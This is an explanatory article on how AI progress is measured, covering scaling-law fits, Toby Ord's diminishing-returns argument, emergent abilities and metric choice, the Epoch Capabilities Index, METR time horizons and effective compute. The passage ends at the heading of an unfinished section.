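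Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to the smaller models or datasets in a benchmark of published results, then compared how well each predicted the results for the larger ones. The bent curve predicted best on 69% of the image-recognition tasks and 75% of the language tasks. No simpler formula was best on more than 14% of either. These predictions were for points outside the fit. A close fit to known points would be little evidence for the formula, because a curve with enough bends can follow any smooth line.

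The method still cannot reliably predict a bend beyond the range of the data it is fitted to. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from a single best-fitting curve are inherently uncertain, even when the curve allows for bends.

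An ordinary power law with a floor already works well for pretraining loss. In the five language-modelling tests in Caballero and colleagues' benchmark, its typical error was between 0.03% and 0.17%, compared with 0.04% to 0.10% for the bent curve. The simpler curve was better for the smallest model. Bends are a more serious problem for forecasts of particular skills, some of which seem to appear suddenly.

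### From loss to task performance

Developers mostly care about what a model can do, so they would like to predict test scores from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined this link in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), using an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

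The link between loss and test performance also depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions asked in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code. This is a particular problem for comparisons between generations, because developers change their training text from one model to the next and have to choose a common text for comparing them.

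Even the same task can behave differently in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

Some of this irregularity may come from the experiments rather than the models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend emerged in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also cite several studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to do equally well on tasks, even when they differed in size or amount of training text. They accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Until then, the 39% figure is a good reason to check each task separately, though it comes from one collection of tasks and may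 not apply to others.

### How far a comparison can go

The best public evidence supports predictions of loss over about a factor of 100, as long as the developer uses the same kind of text and training method throughout. The forecasts for Marin's Delphi model and for the particle-physics models reached about that far, with errors well under 1%. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 reached much further, but outsiders could not check it. Caballero and colleagues describe accurate predictions over a factor of more than 100,000, but these used results that already existed.

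Extrapolating by two orders of magnitude would cover the 67-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but not the 5,000-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But the extrapolation starts from the largest run used in the fit, which need not be the previous generation. A developer with many recent runs may have to extrapolate only a little. An outsider who applies DeepMind's formula to GPT-6, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, extrapolates to between 170,000 and 670,000 times the largest of DeepMind's fixed compute budgets. OpenAI's training text, network design and training methods have also changed since DeepMind's experiments.

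At that distance, an outsider can reasonably expect more compute to lower pretraining loss if the developer uses it well, but should not rely on the second decimal place of a prediction. Predicted differences between models are safer than predicted levels, because the floor cancels out. The floors in the published and refitted versions of DeepMind's formula differ by 0.13, which is more than the improvement either version predicts for Chinchilla from a hundredfold increase in compute. That predicted improvement is 0.12 in the published version and 0.09 in the refitted one, a difference of only about 0.03.

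## Does a straight line on a log chart mean diminishing returns?

Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. Whether a straight line shows this depends on which axis is logarithmic. If only the vertical axis is, the gains get larger with each step. If only the horizontal axis is, returns diminish severely. If both are, output grows as the input raised to a power equal to the line's slope, so returns diminish when the slope is below 1 and increase when it is above 1.

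By this definition, the returns to training compute clearly diminish when loss is the measure. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short post on the writer Gwern's website, says this has always been true and that the phrase should mean results worse than the known power law predicts. A model can therefore match the power law exactly and still show diminishing returns in the ordinary sense.

### Ord's argument from the loss curves

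The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that scaling is much less efficient than it looks on the usual charts. His main example is OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which loss falls in a straight line as compute, text or parameters increase. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that each line runs between opposite corners of the chart. Any falling power law would look like this if plotted the same way, so the apparent steepness doesn't show how quickly loss falls.

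The axis labels are more informative. On the compute chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. If both axes had five centimetres for each factor of ten, the line would run 30 centimetres across and drop only 1.5.

Ord then defines accuracy as one over the loss, a = 1/L. Since OpenAI's exponent for compute is 0.050, accuracy grows as compute to the power 1/20, which means

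C = k·a²⁰.

Raising accuracy by 10% takes 6.7 times as much compute (1.1²⁰), and doubling it takes about a million times as much. The power is 20 for compute, about 11 for text and about 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but Ord notes that the power is rarely above 3 for such problems.

He makes the same point about the GPT series. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each noticeably better than their predecessors, but in most fields people would expect a noticeable improvement from about 70 times the resources.

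### Is one over loss a good measure of quality?

Loss is already a logarithm, so halving it is a bigger change than it sounds. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 reduces perplexity from 403 (e⁶) to 20 (e³). The table describes the same millionfold increase in compute in several ways.

| Measure | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6 | 3 | 2 times lower |
| Ord's accuracy, 1/loss | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 times higher |
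| Loss above a floor of 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 times lower |
| Perplexity | 403 | 20 | 20 times lower |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 0.25% | 5% | 20 times higher |

The last row is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which equals one over the perplexity. Over this range, compute grew as roughly the 4.6th power of that mean. The 20th power therefore results partly from how Ord defined accuracy.

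His definition, one over loss, is still a reasonable way to score a compressor. Loss also measures compression, so a text takes half as many bits to store at a loss of 3 as at a loss of 6. One over loss is therefore proportional to the amount of text that fits in a given amount of storage.

Loss is not an obvious way to score an assistant. By Ord's measure, Chinchilla's calculated loss makes it only about 3% more accurate than Gopher, yet it did much better on tests of ability. Perplexity is no better a measure of usefulness, since a 20-fold drop does not make a model 20 times as useful.

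Ord's measure also has a ceiling. If the irreducible loss is between 1.69 and 1.82, as the two versions of DeepMind's formula imply, the highest possible accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.59. No amount of compute could then double the accuracy of a model with a loss of 3.

### The bend in Chinchilla's curve

In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the curve of loss against compute is not quite straight on log-log axes. Ord concludes from this that the compute needed for better quality grows even faster than a power law.

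This is correct for the whole loss, but a floor alone can produce such a bend. Under DeepMind's published formula, the curve's slope is −0.067 at a loss of 3 and −0.024 at a loss of 2. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor, follows an exact power law. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, or 50 times with the refitted constants, whereas halving the whole loss took a million times as much in OpenAI's chart.

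The bend alone is poor evidence that scaling is failing, because it would appear even if every hundredfold increase in compute removed the same share of the avoidable loss. But subtracting a floor does not make returns proportional to compute, and it does not prove that the underlying relation is a power law, because the floor is itself estimated from the fit.

### Test scores and log-x charts

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plotted the score against the compute used to train the model, and the other against the compute it used to answer. The scores rose in nearly straight lines, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

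In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also for Forethought, Ord proposes calling such graphs "log-x charts". He contrasts them with charts of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which use a logarithmic vertical axis that makes exponential progress look steady. A log-x chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so progress that looks steady requires exponentially rising costs.

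Brute force typically needs exponentially more compute to make steady gains. Ord compared o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Those results also formed nearly straight lines on log-x charts, mostly between scores of 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, but the shape of OpenAI's lines could not show whether he was right.

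No test score can follow a straight line forever, because it can't exceed 100%. The full curve is usually S-shaped, and the straight part is its middle. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests that the chance of success on any one task follows such a curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On this view, the slope for a whole test depends partly on its questions, and is gentler when they vary widely in difficulty than when they are all about equally hard.

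Log-x charts can also exaggerate the difference between two models. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored up to 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 32% for o1 about three months earlier. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. The high-compute o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Since nobody had tested the two models at the same cost, Ord considered the chart only weak evidence that o3 was better.

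He would have been more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its choice, can produce a steeper slope. In the ideal case, it halves the exponent in the amount of computation the program needs, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. By contrast, cutting the computation a system needs to a third at every score would only move its line to the left.

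### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) later used the two o1 charts to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. Both horizontal axes appear to cover a factor of 100. Over that range, increasing inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain. He combines this result with earlier estimates of how inference and training compute trade off.

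| Gain | Pretraining | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One whole-numbered GPT step | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Only the first row comes directly from OpenAI's charts, and even in that row, a gain of 33 points for each 100-fold increase in compute would make the increase for reinforcement learning about 4,000-fold. A chart from the launch of o3 is closer to Ord's figure, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. The second row is very sensitive to the ratio between the slopes. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, instead of twice as many, the last entry would be about 30,000.

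Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because developers started with so little of it. If a tenfold increase takes it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, as they appear to have done for Grok 4 based on xAI's launch chart, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A further millionfold increase would be impossible in the foreseeable future. Ord expected developers to rely more on inference compute, which they must pay for every time someone uses the model.

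Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, on tasks a model can already solve, extra inference compute often helps more than extra reinforcement learning. But it argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, since Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers. Better methods may also change the slope. In one study that used much less compute, a newer training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used one. Ord had said this kind of improvement would matter, although it may not carry over to the largest models.

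There is less disagreement that the cheap gains are temporary. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* also predicts that growth in compute for reinforcement learning will slow, eventually to about fourfold a year. In a February 2026 discussion, Ord said that at least one more tenfold increase was probably still affordable, and that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026 (Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He thought the boost to AI progress from adding compute would roughly halve, but he did not rule out a new kind of scaling.

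### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of reaching a fixed score has meanwhile fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

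The drop in that example is much faster than the average, which would be 47-fold over 18 months. The decline also slows with time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

Ord had assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, so he expected a 1,000-fold drop to take around five years. At 13-fold a year, it would take 2.7 years. His assumed rate now looks too low, although his forecast was about the ARC-AGI puzzles, where costs may not fall at the average rate.

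Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Epoch AI's reply to Ord in February 2026 put the rate at 5- to 10-fold. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

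The price that a typical buyer faces may have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. One likely reason for the gap is that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. The index is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated annual rate by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6.

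The price of a given score can fall even while returns to compute diminish. If every score becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, the whole line on a log-x chart moves left but keeps its slope, so the next equal gain still multiplies the current cost by the same factor. The shift can matter far more than the slope to someone who needs a particular task done, but the slope still determines how much the next improvement costs a developer trying to stay ahead of competitors.

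### How much is the next point worth?

Ord and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agree about the shape of the curve. In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". But he claims that the value of linearly increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

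If each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence, every row below has the same line on a log-x chart but different returns in value.

| Each point multiplies value by | Value after 100 times the compute | Returns in value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | diminishing |
| 10 | 100 times | proportional |
| 20 | 400 times | increasing |

Super-exponential growth would mean that the multiplier keeps rising, so returns would eventually increase. Altman gives no data for this claim. His statement that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is also doubtful, because the list price for output fell only sixfold.

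OpenAI has since published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. Ben West raised them as an objection to Ord in the February discussion, since they could mean that value keeps pace with cost. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue. He thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI buy more compute, or that the company set its prices to match its investment. The matching growth rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

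Task length is another possible measure of value. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps in which any error is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. With s at one half, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

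The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues measured what happens in practice by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but the larger ones kept the total correct for far longer. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before each answer removed it. The experiment shows a clear benefit from size, but it covers at most four sizes from any one family, which is too few to establish how fast the benefit grows.

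Longer tasks normally cost more when people do them, too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses human labour as the comparison, with a task twice as long costing twice as much. By that standard, a model's returns have not diminished if its cost also doubles, but they have if its cost grows faster than the length of the task, unless longer tasks are worth more per hour. Value may also have thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be worth the money if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

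Other industries have thrived under power laws with diminishing returns. Wright's law holds that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, halving the cost takes 8.6 times as much production. Costs can still fall exponentially over time if production grows exponentially, which is one explanation of Moore's law. At 20%, the slope is much steeper than for AI, where doubling compute lowers the total loss by 3.4% under OpenAI's law and the excess loss by about 10% under DeepMind's. Manufacturers can also sell the units they produce along the way, while an AI developer must pay for a training run first and recover the cost later.

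Ord concedes much of the case for investment. In *The Scaling Paradox*, he writes that AI progress over time is impressive even if progress per unit of resources is not, and that real-world effects may scale much better than technical measures. He thinks early believers in scaling had good reason for enthusiasm, because training runs were still cheap enough for companies to make them thousands of times larger, and the possible benefits included replacing much of human labour.

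Companies now have less room for such increases. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarterly figure equals an annual rate of about $40 billion, which would pass $1 trillion in less than two and a half years at fourfold growth.

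## Do abilities jump, or does the measuring scale make them seem to?

Some test scores have stayed near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then risen steeply. Smoothly diminishing returns would instead suggest a modest gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers disagree about whether the models' abilities jump or the scoring makes them seem to.

### Emergent abilities

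In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They said such abilities could not be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models, and they listed dozens of examples.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
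| Exam-style questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Google's PaLM succeeded at the last task with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major change of design. Before that, scaling had seemed unable to solve the task. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's design or training objective might be the reason.

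The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text and differences in design might explain this.

### The choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that many of the jumps come from strict scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

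| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of ten right in a row | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Improving from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the strict score, while the smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten.

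Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each one, and the improvement was gradual. By generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict score.

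Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at published BIG-bench results. At most 5 of the 39 scoring methods produced possible jumps, and two methods accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand. One requires an exact match with the correct answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model rates the right option as most likely and none otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a 0 into a 1. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps disappeared. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many of all BIG-bench results use those two methods.

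The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as they grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

In an interview with HAI, Stanford's AI institute, Schaeffer attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric. He and his co-authors conclude more cautiously in the paper that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they accept that others may be real.

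### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

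A jump in a strict score can also matter in practice, even if the underlying curve is smooth. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If someone needs ten correct tokens in a row, the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 changes what the model can do for them. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. Their result still helps forecasters, who can follow the smooth measure and estimate when the strict one will rise.

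The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some of the reported jumps in ability but not all of them. One piece of evidence comes from training the same network several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its starting parameters and the order of its training data. The runs can form two separate groups, those that learn a task and those that fail.

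Averages over many runs can hide a split between runs that learn a task and runs that fail. Suppose runs that learn the task score 90% and runs that fail score 5%. If a tenth of the runs succeed at one size and six-tenths at a larger size, the average rises from 13.5% to 56%, although no run scores near 56%. A developer who trains only one large model sees one of the two outcomes. The survey also cites sudden reorganisation inside networks.

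The October 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. There is strong evidence that scoring methods created many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but it does not rule out real jumps in ability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single test covers a limited range of ability, so comparing models several years apart requires many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them by a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

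score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, models one, two and three units above the difficulty score 73%, 88% and 95%. A developer whose models start at 50% and improve by one unit a year would see yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 points, even though C rises at a constant rate.

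Benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard have a high α, which can make steady progress look like a jump. As a model goes from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it, its score rises from 27% to 73% if α is 1, but from 2% to 98% if α is 4.

Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third model tested on both. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 95% on the easier and 50% on the harder. The harder benchmark is then about 2.9 units more difficult. If another model, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 73%, its ability is about one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 3.9 units above the easier one's. Ho and colleagues used software to do this for all the data at once, finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of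 model and benchmark.

The scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the scores unchanged. So does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit themselves by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a different scale from the original. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that this change moved GPT-5's score from about 2.7 to 150. GPT-5's score is 1.5 times GPT-4o's on the original scale but 1.2 times on the public one. "Twice as capable" therefore has no meaning on the ECI, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

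The ratio between two gains doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the second gain is 1.1 times the first whichever zero and unit are used. They also found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, and faster after April 2024. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

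Lewis objects that even the gains depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would change the distances between models. He thinks this matters more for small gaps than for the overall trend. A bigger concern is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 may partly reflect the choice of tests. If so, the measured rate of progress is unreliable, though the order of the models is still fairly reliable.

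Ability also has more than one dimension. Claude models did better on a test of software repairs than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test with images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the model's horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

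The curve has the same form as the one behind the ECI:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the steepness. The logarithm of h takes the place of ability and the logarithm of t takes the place of difficulty, so equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors.

Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores on their original scale predict time horizons fairly well, with the formula

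horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The table applies this formula to three GPT models.

| Model | ECI score, original scale | Gain | Horizon from the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 minutes | 158 minutes |

The two gains are nearly equal on the ECI, but the second is eight times as large in minutes. A chart of ECI scores would show an almost straight line, while a chart of minutes on a linear axis would show a curve that gets steeper and steeper. At 0.55 units a year, the formula gives a horizon that grows 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months. On a logarithmic axis, which METR often uses, the horizon also rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis therefore regards the two charts as essentially the same, with different vertical axes.

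The logarithmic axis can also mislead, because equal ratios of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, so the first part of the growth since then was probably the easiest.

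### Recent values and their limits

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. The next models came close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the set had few very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

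METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

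On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of any professional's two-hour jobs. The tasks are self-contained and software can check the results, while most real work depends on context and other people. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows it. Even within METR's set, the 50% success rate is an average. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

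The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. He or she also found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

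Horizons also depend on what models are allowed to do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a different set of 43 benchmarks and tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled only about once a year since 2019.

Models may perform much worse in everyday work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons calculated from ECI scores with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores,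 met its standard for an employee.

### What each scale permits

| Measure | Is one model better? | Was one gain larger than another? | Is one model twice as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Yes on that test, if neither is near the floor or ceiling | Only in questions answered | Only in questions answered |
| ECI | Yes, on average across its benchmarks | Yes, if the assumed curve is right | No meaning |
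| Time horizon | Yes, on similar tasks | Depends on whether gains are in hours or doublings | Only in task length |

Comparing rates of progress requires a scale on which equal gains mean the same thing throughout. METR used the ECI this way in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate does not mean that the models became twice as capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits outsiders' ability to check METR's conclusions.

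Time horizons have a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another. But treating hours as units of ability leads to strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and Opus 4.6 added seven, which would make that one step a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI. The same step was about 1.3 doublings, compared with nearly six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

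## Does the same compute mean the same thing in different years?

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on the exam-style test MMLU. A chart of training compute would show the two models at about the same height, because a count of operations doesn't include the effect of five years of improvements in methods and training text.

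### Effective compute

Researchers allow for better methods by calculating effective compute. They compare how many operations an old method and a new one need to reach the same result, such as a given loss. The ratio is the new method's efficiency gain, and

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times its predecessor's compute and a method that is three times as efficient. The old method would have needed 10 × 3 = 30 times the predecessor's compute to do as well, so the new model counts as a thirtyfold increase in compute. That is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, with 1 coming from the extra compute and 0.48 from the better method.

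Effective compute depends on the baseline method and the measure of performance. A model's figure is higher relative to a 2018 method than a 2023 one, so two figures are comparable only if they share a baseline. They must also use the same measure of performance. Reinforcement learning, for example, can greatly raise test scores without changing pretraining loss, so it can show a large efficiency gain on test scores but none on pretraining loss.

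Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, doesn't fit the definition well. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so the apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold is misleading. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could not use distillation to get a better model with the same compute.

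### How fast methods improve

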